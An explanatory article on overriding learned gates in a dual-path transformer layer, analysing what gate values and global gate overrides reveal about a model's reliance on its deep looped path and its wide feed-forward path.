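# Overriding learned gates to test whether a model relies on its deep and wide paths

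## A layer with two paths and learned gates

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the output of one part of a neural network layer. In a gate override, a researcher replaces a trained network's learned gate values with chosen ones, runs the network without retraining it, and measures how much worse its predictions become. If a layer has two parallel parts, each with its own gate, setting one gate to 0 removes that part and leaves the other running. The worsening in predictions may indicate how much the model relies on the missing part.

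*A Dual-Path Architecture for Scaling Compute and Capacity in LLMs* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *Some Tokens Think, Others Remember*, introduces a layer with two paths. The deep path applies one set of weights several times in a row, and the wide path applies a larger set of weights once. Every layer computes two gates for each token, and these set how much each path contributes to the result.

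### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Nearly all language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at any point in the stack is called the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

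A layer changes the hidden state with two operations. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The length of the longer list is the network's width, and a wider network has more weights.

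A residual connection carries the old hidden state around each of the two operations, and the model adds the operation's result to it. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) picture this as a stream that attention and the feed-forward network each add to. An ordinary layer therefore computes a correction to its input, and if the correction is zero, the input passes through unchanged.

Before each operation, the model also normalises the input by rescaling a copy of the hidden state to a standard size. The dual-path layer uses RMSNorm, which divides the copy by the root mean square of its entries. The state on the residual connection is not rescaled. So if an earlier step doubles the hidden state, attention and the feed-forward network still get practically the same input, but the corrections they add are half as large relative to the state.

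Cross-entropy is the usual score for the predictions. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many tokens is the loss, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. Frey and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 50,304 = 10.83 nats. (They used GPT-2's tokenizer, which has only 50,257 entries. The rest are unused padding, added because rounding up to a multiple of 64 speeds up the computation by about 25%, according to a note on the nanoGPT training code that Willison (2023) reposted.) When a model's loss rises by one nat, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens falls by a factor of 2.7.

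### Compute and capacity

Frey and colleagues distinguish between compute, the number of operations a layer applies to the hidden state one after another, and capacity, the number of weights available at a single step. Increasing either can make a layer more powerful. In an ordinary transformer, each added layer increases both, since it brings one more step and a new set of weights. But there is no obvious reason why every token should need them in the same proportion. Recalling the second most common gas in the atmosphere requires a stored fact, while calculating a sum with several terms requires intermediate results that are used to compute later ones.

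Looped transformers run the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation steps without adding weights. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models, of 1 to 40 million parameters, on synthetic biographies and estimated from the loss how much biographical information each had memorised. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. Looping greatly improved scores on nested arithmetic modulo 23, where the models had no room to write out intermediate steps. At the hardest setting, a two-layer model scored 7.5% when it ran once and 78.0% when it looped six times. A model with twelve separate layers, which performs as many layer computations as the six-loop model, scored 34.8%.

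Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, followed memorised facts through the loops. They scored each fact by how far the model's prediction beat a uniform guess, so a birth city drawn from 200 could score at most 7.64 bits. In models they trained only on the final loop's output, facts became readable gradually from one loop to the next. They became readable later when the model had more people to memorise, though the amount readable at the end hardly changed. Looping affected when facts became available but left the amount stored about the same.

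Looping looks less favourable when compared with an unlooped model that uses the same compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a scaling law to 116 training runs. They found that a 410-million-parameter model with four loops performs about as well as an unlooped model of 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped model of a billion. Those figures are based on average loss over web text, which doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters, run for three passes, with an unlooped model of 3.9 billion that uses the same compute at inference and was trained on the same data. The scores were close on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 81.6 for the looped model and 82.8 for the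 unlooped one. The looped model did much worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, scoring 58.9 against 67.9.

Frey's group had already run into this shortage. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (March 2026), Frey, Shomali and colleagues let each layer of a 12-layer model iterate up to three times. The model beat a 36-layer one on mathematical text but was less accurate on commonsense questions (0.501 against 0.523). To compensate, they added memory banks, which are tables of learned vectors that the model could look up, and the best version raised the accuracy to 0.511. The dual-path layer addresses the same problem more directly by putting a large feed-forward network next to the loop.

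### Building the dual-path layer

The building block is an ordinary attention-plus-feed-forward unit with one extra number, a gain s. With x for the hidden state that enters, the unit Φ computes

u = x + s · Attn(RMSNorm(x))

Φ(x; s) = u + s · FFN(RMSNorm(u))

In a standard transformer s is 1. Here the model learns it, and it scales both corrections.

The deep path applies one such unit K times. It starts from h^(0) = x and computes

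h^(k) = Φ_deep(h^(k−1); s_d^(k)), for k = 1, …, K

Every step uses the same attention and feed-forward weights but has its own gain, softplus(α) = ln(1 + e^α), which is always positive. Because α starts at −7, the initial gain is about 0.0009, so the loop's output is very close to x at first and moves away from it during training.

One might expect the path to return the last state, h^(K). Instead it returns a mixture of all the states along the way. A small router, a linear projection of the current state and of the step's position in the sequence, produces a number q_k between 0 and 1 after each step. For K = 4 the mixture is

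h_deep = q_1 h^(1) + (1 − q_1) q_2 h^(2) + (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) q_3 h^(3) + (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)(1 − q_3) h^(4)

The coefficients always sum to 1. Their form comes from models that learn when to stop. If q_k is the probability that a token stops at step k, given that it has reached that step, then each coefficient is the overall probability of stopping at that step, and the last step gets the remaining probability. The dual-path layer always runs all K steps and mixes their outputs afterwards. But a token whose q_1 is close to 1 gets a deep output close to that of a single pass, whatever K is. This is easy to overlook when a model is said to "use four loops".

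The wide path is simpler:

h_wide = Φ_wide(x; s_w)

The wide path starts from the same x as the deep path, has attention of the same shape, and applies a larger feed-forward network once. Its gain also starts at about 0.0009.

Then come the gates. A linear projection of the layer's input gives two numbers, (ℓ_d, ℓ_w) = xW_g + b_g, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1:

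g_d = σ(ℓ_d), g_w = σ(ℓ_w)

W_g and b_g start at zero, so both gates start at 0.5 for every token. Each gate is a single number that multiplies a path's whole output vector. The two are independent, which means that they need not sum to 1; a token can have both gates nearly open, or both nearly shut. The layer's output is

y = g_d h_deep + g_w h_wide

There is a complication in this last equation. Each path's output already contains the layer's input, because each path has residual connections of its own. Write D_d = h_deep − x and D_w = h_wide − x for the path updates, that is, for what each path adds. Then

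y = (g_d + g_w) x + g_d D_d + g_w D_w

The gates weight the two updates, and the sum of the gates, called the input scale, multiplies the input that the layer passes on. The input scale starts at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as in an ordinary residual connection, but after training it can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Its effect compounds from layer to layer. An input scale of 1.1 at each of 16 layers would multiply the original state by 4.6, and one of 0.9 would shrink it to less than a fifth. When Frey and colleagues trained a 32-layer version, it diverged until they capped the input scale at 1 by dividing both gates by the same factor, which kept their ratio unchanged.

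Both paths run for every token, whatever the gates' values. In a mixture-of-experts layer, by contrast, a router picks a few feed-forward networks out of many and skips the rest for that token. A gate in a dual-path layer only reweights a path's output, so a layer with a wide gate of 0.01 does exactly as much arithmetic as one with a wide gate of 0.99. The design therefore saves no computation, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge. But because both path updates exist at every token and every layer, an experimenter can measure them or multiply them by numbers other than the learned gate values.

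### One token through one layer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden state has two entries instead of several hundred, that x = (2, 1), and that each of four deep passes adds 0.5 to the second entry. The intermediate states are then (2, 1.5), (2, 2), (2, 2.5) and (2, 3). If the router gives q_1 = 0.2, q_2 = 0.5 and q_3 = 0.5, the mixing coefficients are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and h_deep = (2, 2.2). The second entry is well below the 3 reached by the fourth pass because the first three states have 0.8 of the total weight.

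Let the wide pass add 1 to the first entry, so that h_wide = (3, 1). Suppose finally that the projection of x gives ℓ_d = 0.41 and ℓ_w = −1.39. The sigmoids of these are g_d = 0.6 and g_w = 0.2, and the output is

y = 0.6 · (2, 2.2) + 0.2 · (3, 1) = (1.8, 1.52)

The first entry fell from 2 to 1.8, although the deep path left it unchanged and the wide path raised it. This happened because the input scale in the second form of the equation is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which shrinks x to (1.6, 0.8). The deep path then adds 0.6 · (0, 1.2) = (0, 0.72), and the wide path adds 0.2 · (1, 0) = (0.2, 0). These gated updates have lengths 0.72 and 0.2, so the deep share is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78.

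### The model under test

Frey and colleagues trained dual-path models of many sizes and single-path controls, and used one dual-path model for most of their interventions. It has 16 layers, a hidden state of 768 numbers and 483 million parameters, and its deep path runs K = 4 times. They trained it on 38 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

Its designers gave each path half of each layer's budget of 80 million floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) per token. They call this a feed-forward budget, though their formula also counts the matrix multiplications in attention. By that formula, the deep path's four passes take 38.9 million operations, about 9.7 million each, and the wide path's single pass takes 39.8 million. Despite this nearly equal compute, the wide path has seven times as many feed-forward weights, roughly 17.5 million per layer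 compared with 2.5 million, because its feed-forward network has an effective width of 7,616 and the deep path's has 1,088.

With its learned gates in place, the model has a loss of 2.148 nats per token on GSM8K, 3.026 on WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and 4.129 on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions). This means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 12%, 5% and 1.6%, respectively. All three losses are far below the 10.83 nats of uniform guessing, so an intervention has plenty of room to raise them. Starting from these baselines, Frey and colleagues fixed the gates at chosen values, shuffled them between tokens, overrode them for one kind of token at a time, and forced the deep path to run anywhere from one to ten times.

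## What gate values show without an intervention

Running a dual-path model without overriding its gates yields both gate values and both path updates for every token at every layer. Frey and colleagues call the learned gates "directly interpretable" and treat them as showing how the trained model divides its budget. This is a fair reading of what each layer adds to the hidden state, but reliance is a different quantity: how much worse the model predicts when a path is removed. Gate values might predict reliance well or badly, and the evidence from related architectures is mixed.

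### Deep share and update cosine

A gate multiplies an update, and updates vary in size. Frey and colleagues therefore weight each gate by the length of its update and compute the deep share:

deep share = g_d‖D_d‖ / (g_d‖D_d‖ + g_w‖D_w‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The deep share is 1 when the whole update came from the deep path and 0 when it all came from the wide path.

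Suppose a token has a deep gate of 0.9 and a wide gate of 0.2, but the deep update has length 0.1 and the wide update has length 2. The gated lengths are 0.09 and 0.4, so the deep share is 0.09 / 0.49, or about 0.18. The deep path supplies less than a fifth of the update even though its gate is four and a half times as large as the wide gate.

The deep share ignores direction, so Frey and colleagues also record the cosine between the two updates:

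cosine = (D_d · D_w) / (‖D_d‖ ‖D_w‖)

The cosine between the two gated updates is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Two gated updates of length 1 always give a deep share of 0.5, but their sum has length 2, 1.41 or 0 in these three cases. If the cosine is close to +1, either path could probably replace the other, so even a path with a large share might be dispensable.

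In the middle layers the cosines were mostly low, and Frey and colleagues conclude that the two paths process their input differently. A low cosine rules out the two updates being scaled copies of each other, but unrelated vectors also produce low cosines. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.04 of zero. A low cosine also doesn't show whether later layers use either update.

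Neither measure includes the input scale, g_d + g_w, through which a gate has an effect even if its path adds nothing. If the gates are again 0.9 (deep) and 0.2 (wide) and the deep update is exactly zero, the deep share is 0. Yet closing the deep gate would cut the input scale from 1.1 to 0.2, making the wide update 5.5 times as large relative to the scaled input.

The overall size of the gates is even harder to interpret. Halving both gates halves the layer's output, but normalisation gives the next layer's attention practically the same input as before, so two small gates don't mean that a layer has little effect.

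### Patterns in the dual-path model

The wide path has the larger share in the middle layers. The mean deep share is between 0.28 and 0.40 in layers 2 to 9 (numbered from 0 to 15) and rises to about 0.5 to 0.6 in the last two layers. Frey and colleagues found the same pattern in models with two, three and four deep passes, and in models that gave the deep path 25, 50 or 75% of the compute.

They also sorted tokens by part of speech, using the language-processing library spaCy and an extra rule to catch digits and operators. Spaces, punctuation and symbols such as "=" had the highest deep shares. Adverbs, particles, pronouns, adjectives and verbs had the lowest, and this order was stable across WikiText-103, TriviaQA and GSM8K. According to the paper's abstract, arithmetic tokens also tend to have high deep shares, but this fits operators better than digits. Numerals as a class rank in the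 middle, next to nouns, although the numbers do have high deep shares in the one GSM8K solution that the paper prints in colour.

The deep share also seems to vary with the task. Frey and colleagues took a thousand samples each from GSM8K and TriviaQA and aligned them at the word "Answer". In the late layers, the tokens after that word had a clearly higher deep share in GSM8K. They interpreted this as the model routing more deeply on a reasoning task than on a knowledge task. But GSM8K solutions contain many equals signs and operators, while trivia answers are mostly names, so the difference between tasks may be the same difference between token types.

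The gates also become more one-sided in later layers. In layers 0 to 4, most tokens have two small gates of similar size. In layers 10 to 15, one cluster of tokens has a deep gate near 1 and another has a wide gate near 1. The plot includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether removing the wide path would have little effect on tokens in the first cluster.

The layer-by-layer plot, which is the most detailed view of the gates, may also come from a different model than the override results. Its caption gives feed-forward widths of 4,864 for the deep path and 24,448 for the wide one, which match the 880-million-parameter model from the larger compute budget. The model in the table of overrides has 483 million parameters and widths of 1,600 and 11,392. (These are configured widths, and the code uses about two thirds of them.) If the caption is right, matching the gates to the losses under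 override layer by layer assumes that both models learned the same pattern.

### Routing weight and causal effect

The most direct comparison of routing weights with the effects of removal comes from another architecture, Attention Residuals, which replaces the running sum of an ordinary residual connection with a weighted average of earlier states. The model computes the weights separately for each token, and they add up to 1. Block Attention Residuals, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, groups the layers into blocks and averages over one summary per block. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) examined a model of this kind with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, which had learned its routing from scratch.

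Javadov sorted the states that enter the average into four sources: the token embedding, the current unfinished block, the block completed just before it, and all older blocks. To remove a source, Javadov set its weights to zero and divided the other weights by their sum, which also increases the weights of the remaining sources. With the average weights in the feed-forward sublayers, removing the embedding's 0.228 would raise the current block's weight from 0.603 to about 0.78.

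The test used 200 short retrieval prompts. Each contained two to four names with a value for each, a question about the value paired with one of the names, and four candidate answers. Javadov measured how much each removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer.

The study also included an inert control, an ordinary model of the same size that Javadov loaded into the Block Attention Residuals code. Its weights depend only on the number of available sources, S, and not on the text. The current block gets e³/(S − 1 + e³), and the other sources share the rest equally. The current block's weight is therefore 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight, and the measured average of 0.840 agreed with the formula. A plot of these weights would show a neat pattern of information flow, though none of it came from training. The current block's average weight was 0.840 in both attention and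 feed-forward sublayers, but the measured harm from removing it was 2.64 in attention sublayers and 8.82 in feed-forward sublayers.

In the model with learned routing, weight and effect came apart further:

| Source | Weight in attention | Cost of removal | Weight in feed-forward | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
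| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the current block had more than twice the embedding's weight, but removing it did a fifth as much damage as removing the embedding. The last completed block had about 0.09 of the weight in both kinds of sublayer, and removing it had no detectable effect in either.

The comparison is approximate because Javadov averaged the weights over all layers, at the final token of the prompts that the model solved, but measured the effects of removal on all 200 prompts. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the layers, where its weight may be well above the 0.228 average, so a layer-by-layer comparison might show a better match. The study covers one trained model on one artificial task, which the model got right 54% of the time (guessing would give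 25%). Javadov also points out that a source whose removal does no harm may still carry information that another source supplies.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a comparison at single tokens, because a routing weight multiplies an expert's output much as a gate multiplies a path's. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) picked 200 token positions in each of five layers of each of three such models. At each position they deleted the active expert with the highest routing weight, then the one with the lowest, and compared the two changes in loss. If more important experts had higher weights, the first deletion should increase the loss more. It reliably did so in only one of the fifteen layers, the last layer of OLMoE, and even there the average difference was just 0.23 standard deviations. Statistics gathered over a whole corpus, such as how often the router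 picks an expert, were not reliable predictors in any of 60 tests.

Redundancy among experts may explain why OLMoE's routing weights carried little or no signal about which deletions were harmful before the last layer. In the early and middle layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, deleting seven of a token's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. If nearly every deletion is harmless, the weights can't identify the harmful ones. In the last layer, where the weights carried some signal, the same treatment raised the loss by 0.43 nats. A dual-path layer has only two paths and so presumably less redundancy, but some layers may matter much more than others, and a mean deep share doesn't show which.

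Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about attention weights, then a popular way to explain a model's predictions. According to Engmann and colleagues, Jain and Wallace showed that the weights do not predict the effect of perturbing the corresponding inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and they proposed other tests.

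### Gates that learn to mark dispensable computation

Gate values can be good guides if training is designed to make them so. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe GateSkip, which puts a gate on the output of every attention and feed-forward step of a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with a penalty that pushes the gates towards 0. At inference they ranked the tokens at each layer by average gate value and skipped the layer for the lowest-ranked tokens.

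When the gated model skipped low-gate tokens to save 15% of its compute, it averaged 22.1% on two benchmarks that require written-out reasoning, compared with 23.5% when it skipped nothing. The same Llama model without gates scored 31.0% when it skipped nothing and only 1.7% when it skipped tokens at random to save 15%. Adding the gates therefore lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, but skipping low-gate tokens lowered it by only another 1.4.

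That success probably comes partly from fine-tuning, during which Laitenberger and colleagues gradually lowered the share of tokens that each layer processed from 100% to 80%. This let the network adapt to skipping. In another run they froze the network and trained only the gates. Accuracy was much lower, at 14.9% without skipping, but it fell only to 12.7% with 15% less compute. The ranking therefore seems to identify dispensable computation even in a network that could not adapt to losing it.

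In one attention layer, the tokens worth processing had gates of about 0.702, while the tokens to skip had gates between 0.68 and 0.695. A gate of 0.69 in that layer therefore marks a token that can skip the module, though it could easily be misread as the module working at 69% strength. The ranges also shift by a few thousandths between layers, so only a token's rank within its layer is informative.

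Laitenberger and colleagues are less careful in interpreting a heatmap of gates for a single prompt, a polite request for help with building a chemical weapon. The gates were high on "chemical weapon" and "please", and they speculate that the model might be weighing the request against its politeness. They did not test this by overriding the gates. "Chemical weapon" may stand out because content words tended to get higher gates than function words.

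Frey and colleagues describe no penalty on large gates in the dual-path model, and both paths ran for every token throughout training. Training therefore put no pressure on the model to close the gate on a path that contributes nothing useful, so a large gate may well multiply an update that the model doesn't need.

### Compute allocation on tasks of known difficulty

A weaker claim is that gate values show which tokens need more computation. Testing it requires knowing how hard each token or problem is. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) built ANIRA for tasks whose difficulty they could set. ANIRA is a looped transformer that chooses how many passes to give each token. One version picks the number before the loop starts, and the other decides after each pass whether to stop. The training loss discourages using many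 passes.

Both versions used more passes for harder problems, and solved nearly all of them, on nested arithmetic with 3 to 16 operations and on tracing dependencies in graphs of 3 to 30 nodes. In an artificial language, the expected number of passes per token correlated with how much the token widened the set of possible parses (0.67 for the version that decides early, 0.46 for the other). Neither version was given difficulty labels, so a model can learn from training alone to allocate passes according to difficulty.

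But using extra passes did not show that they helped. On standard algorithm problems such as sorting and string matching, the number of passes generally rose with input size, yet accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between ones the models had seen. During training, both versions first raised the number of passes close to the maximum and later reduced it without losing accuracy, so for a while they used more passes than they needed.

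The two versions also learned different policies for the same task. Both solved the graph problems perfectly, but the number of passes depended mainly on how many connections a node had in the version that decided early, and on how far the search had progressed in the other. An allocation depends on the information available to the component that decides, as well as on the computation the token requires.

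The link between difficulty and number of passes disappeared on mathematics problems written in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues fitted both mechanisms to a looped Llama model with up to eight passes and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with three levels, each adding a clause to the question. From the easiest level to the hardest, the early-deciding version's accuracy fell from 45.7% to 5.8%, while its average number of passes went from 6.06 to 5.98. The other version averaged 4.11 passes on the easiest problems and 4.00 on the hardest. The number of clauses is a crude measure of difficulty, and it applies to whole problems rather than tokens. Still, GSM8K has similar word problems, and the gates' lean toward the deep path on its arithmetic symbols may be just as loosely tied to how many passes those tokens need.

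## Switching a path off by fixing its gate

A global gate override is one way to measure how much the dual-path model relies on each path. It sets the gates to the same pair of values for every token in all 16 layers, without changing the weights or the test text. The loss increase is the cross-entropy under the override minus the cross-entropy with the learned gates, in nats per token.

The researcher doesn't retrain the model, so the remaining path can't adapt to make up for the missing one. The loss increase applies only to this set of weights and doesn't show how well a model trained without the path from the start would perform.

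### Closing one layer at a time in highway networks

The technique goes back at least to 2015. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, described highway networks, whose layers compute

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H(x) is the layer's ordinary computation, and T(x) is a learned gate with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. The layer replaces its input with H(x) where T is 1 and copies its input where T is 0.

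Srivastava and colleagues started training with the gates nearly shut. In the two networks they examined most closely, the initial gate biases were −2 and −4, which correspond to gate values of about 0.12 and 0.02, so almost every layer initially just copied its input. They wanted to know whether training had changed this, or whether a trained 50-layer network was still in effect a much shallower one. In a test they called lesioning, they went through the network one layer at a time, setting all of that layer's gates to 0 and recording the network's performance on the full training set.

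The effect of closing a layer depended on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, closing any one early layer clearly raised the error, but closing any one of layers 15 to 45 made almost no difference. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that about 60% of the layers had not learned to contribute to the result. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, closing any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance.

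These results agreed with the networks' normal behavior. For a sample image, most of the change in the state happened in the first 15 layers on MNIST and in the first 40 on CIFAR-100. In this case, how much each layer changed the state was a good guide to which layers mattered. But closing one layer at a time can't show that all the idle layers are dispensable together, because two layers that do the same job would each look idle as long as the other was running.

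Highway networks are unusually well suited to this test. The weights on H(x) and x always sum to 1, so closing the gate passes on the input at full strength. Copying is also normal behavior for the network. Its layers nearly copied their inputs when training began, and in the CIFAR-100 network only a few gates were active for any one image.

Neither of these holds for the dual-path layer. It has no residual connection outside the gates, so closing both of them gives y = 0 and erases the hidden state. No pair of gate values makes the layer simply copy its input. If both gates were closed in every layer, every token in the vocabulary would get the same score (assuming the output layer adds no bias), and the loss would be 10.83 nats, the same as for uniform guessing.

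### Closing a path in all sixteen layers

Frey and colleagues tried four global overrides on their 483-million-parameter model. The table gives the loss for each, with the loss increase in brackets.

| Gates | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2.148 | 4.129 | 3.026 |
| Deep path only (g_d = 1, g_w = 0) | 7.684 (+5.54) | 8.291 (+4.16) | 8.090 (+5.06) |
| Wide path only (g_d = 0, g_w = 1) | 7.574 (+5.43) | 7.747 (+3.62) | 8.655 (+5.63) |
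| Both at 0.5 | 4.744 (+2.60) | 6.707 (+2.58) | 5.749 (+2.72) |
| Both at 1 | 8.541 (+6.39) | 9.099 (+4.97) | 9.211 (+6.19) |

They conclude that the model needs both paths. Removing either one raises the loss by 3.6 to 5.6 nats, which they describe as more than the gap between a model early in training and a fully trained one. On GSM8K, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens falls from about 12% to about 0.05%, whichever path is removed.

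The path that matters more differs by dataset, and it is not always the one the gates favour. On GSM8K, removing the wide path did slightly more damage than removing the deep path, by 0.11 nats, even though the gates lean towards the deep path on arithmetic symbols. On WikiText-103, removing the deep path was worse by 0.57 nats, even though the wide path has the larger share of the update in the middle layers. Only TriviaQA fits the idea that factual recall depends on the wide path, since removing that path was worse there by 0.54 nats. These losses come from a single trained model, and Frey and colleagues give no spread across training runs for them, so the GSM8K difference in particular is weak evidence.

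The loss increases also aren't shares of a total, because the same damage counts towards both single-path increases. On GSM8K the two sum to 10.97 nats, but a rise of 8.68 nats would already bring the loss to the level of uniform guessing.

The bottom row is surprising because both paths contribute at full strength, yet the loss is higher than with either path missing. Frey and colleagues explain that the model trained with bounded gates, so the resulting update is far outside the range of updates in training. That is probably right but incomplete. The bottom row is unusual in the sum of its two gates, since the single-path overrides also set a gate to 1, and in the late layers many tokens have one learned gate close to 1.

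### The input scale under an override

Written in terms of the path updates, the layer's output is

y = (g_d + g_w) x + g_d D_d + g_w D_w

An override aimed at one path's update also changes the input scale, g_d + g_w, and the size of the other path's update. Putting the four settings into the equation gives:

| Override | Layer output | Input scale | Input scale compounded over 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
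| Deep path only | x + D_d | 1 | 1 |
| Wide path only | x + D_w | 1 | 1 |
| Both at 0.5 | x + 0.5 D_d + 0.5 D_w | 1 | 1 |
| Both at 1 | 2x + D_d + D_w | 2 | 65,536 |

With both gates at 1, every layer doubles the state that it carries forward. The updates don't double with it, because both paths compute them from normalised copies of the state. Write x_0 for the state entering the first layer and U_0 to U_15 for the sums D_d + D_w in the 16 layers. The state that leaves the last layer is then

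x_16 = 65,536 x_0 + 32,768 U_0 + 16,384 U_1 + … + 2 U_14 + U_15

The model normalises this state before it makes its prediction, so only the proportions matter. The last layer's update has 1/32,768 of the weight of the first layer's, whereas all 16 updates would have equal weight if the input scale were 1. The override has the same effect as holding the input scale at 1 and setting both gates to 1/2 in the first layer, 1/4 in the second, and so on down to 1/65,536 in the last. The setting that Frey and colleagues label "fully open" therefore nearly switches the late layers off.

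The equation also shows how this row is related to the one above it, because

2x + D_d + D_w = 2 (x + 0.5 D_d + 0.5 D_w)

For the same input, a layer with both gates at 1 gives twice the output of a layer with both gates at 0.5. In the earlier example with x = (2, 1), h_deep = (2, 2.2) and h_wide = (3, 1), the outputs are (5, 3.2) and (2.5, 1.6). Normalisation removes a factor of two, so the two overrides are practically equivalent after one layer. Their effects differ from the second layer onwards, when updates of ordinary size are added to a state that is twice as large in one case as in the other.

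Both settings weight the two paths equally in every layer, so the gap between their losses is due to the input scale. The gap is 3.80 nats on GSM8K, 2.39 on TriviaQA and 3.46 on WikiText-103. On GSM8K and WikiText-103, it is larger than the increase in loss from replacing the learned gates with gates of 0.5. An experimenter who changed the input scale without noticing could easily mistake an effect this large for evidence about a path.

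The bottom row also depends on leaving the gates uncapped. The cap that kept the 32-layer model from diverging would turn gates of 1 and 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, making the two rows identical. Frey and colleagues also tried the cap on the 16-layer model. In single training runs, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.0% to 13.5% and slightly improved predictions on WikiText-103, so the model doesn't seem to benefit from being free to amplify the state.

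### How much damage belongs to the missing path

Three of the overrides have an input scale of 1, which makes them easier to compare with each other than with the learned gates. Going from 0.5/0.5 to a single path raises the loss by these amounts:

| Change from both gates at 0.5 | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the deep path only | +2.94 | +1.58 | +2.34 |
| To the wide path only | +2.83 | +1.04 | +2.91 |

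These increases are still large enough to support the claim that the trained model relies on both paths, but they are much smaller than the headline figures of 3.6 to 5.6 nats. On GSM8K, setting both gates to 0.5, which keeps both paths running, already produces 2.60 of the 5.54 nats attributed to removing the wide path. On TriviaQA, setting both gates to 0.5 accounts for well over half of the increase measured with either path switched off.

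Why should gates of 0.5 cost so much? Part of the answer must be that every token now gets the same mixture of deep and wide. The input scale plays a part here too, because an input scale of 1 isn't what the model learned. Factoring the layer equation makes the two effects visible:

y = (g_d + g_w) [x + p D_d + (1 − p) D_w], where p = g_d / (g_d + g_w)

The number p is the balance between the paths. According to Frey and colleagues, most tokens in the first five layers have two small gates of similar size. If both are 0.1, p is 0.5 and the input scale is 0.2. Raising both gates to 0.5 leaves the balance unchanged but makes the input scale five times as large. Over five such layers, the learned gates would shrink the original token embedding to about 1/3,000 of its size, while the override would pass it on at full size. Later updates would then be added to a far larger remnant of the input.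 The values of 0.1 are invented, but for any pair of small, similar gates in the early layers, the override to 0.5 changes the scale much more than the balance.

Even when two overrides have the same input scale, comparing them measures more than the effect of removing a path. Changing the gates from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) changes the layer's output from x + 0.5 D_d + 0.5 D_w to x + D_d, which removes the wide update but also doubles the deep one. If the two updates have equal length and are at right angles, the total update also gets 41% longer. Some of the 2.94 nats on GSM8K may therefore come from the deep update being too large.

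Choosing different gate values doesn't avoid this problem. Setting g_d = 0.5 and g_w = 0 would keep the deep update at the size it had in the 0.5/0.5 setting, but it would lower the input scale to 0.5, and over 16 layers the original input would shrink to 1/65,536 of its size. The two gates control three quantities (the input scale and the sizes of the two updates), so changing one always changes at least one other. Removing D_w alone requires leaving the gates as they are and replacing the wide path's output, and the experimenter then has to decide what to replace it with.

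A global override also changes the input to every layer after the first, whatever gate values it uses. Each layer passes its altered output to the next, so by the last layer the remaining path is working on off-distribution states, unlike any in the model's training, and the loss includes the resulting errors. With g_d = 1 and g_w = 0, each layer computes y = h_deep, the same equation that Frey and colleagues used for their looped control models, which predict text nearly as well as the dual-path model. The deep path therefore fails on its own in this model because its weights were trained alongside a wide path, not because of the form of the layer.

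Closing a path in every layer at once also doesn't show which layers it matters in. The result is a single number that combines the effects on early layers, where the gates are small and balanced, and late layers, where many tokens use almost only one path. Closing the path one layer at a time, as was done with highway networks, would separate these effects and limit the knock-on effects to the layers above the one being tested.

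### Comparison with guessing from token frequencies

A loss of 8 nats is better than the 10.83 of uniform guessing, but that is a very low bar. A more useful yardstick is a model that ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. If its frequencies match the text, its loss equals the unigram entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is the frequency of token t and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

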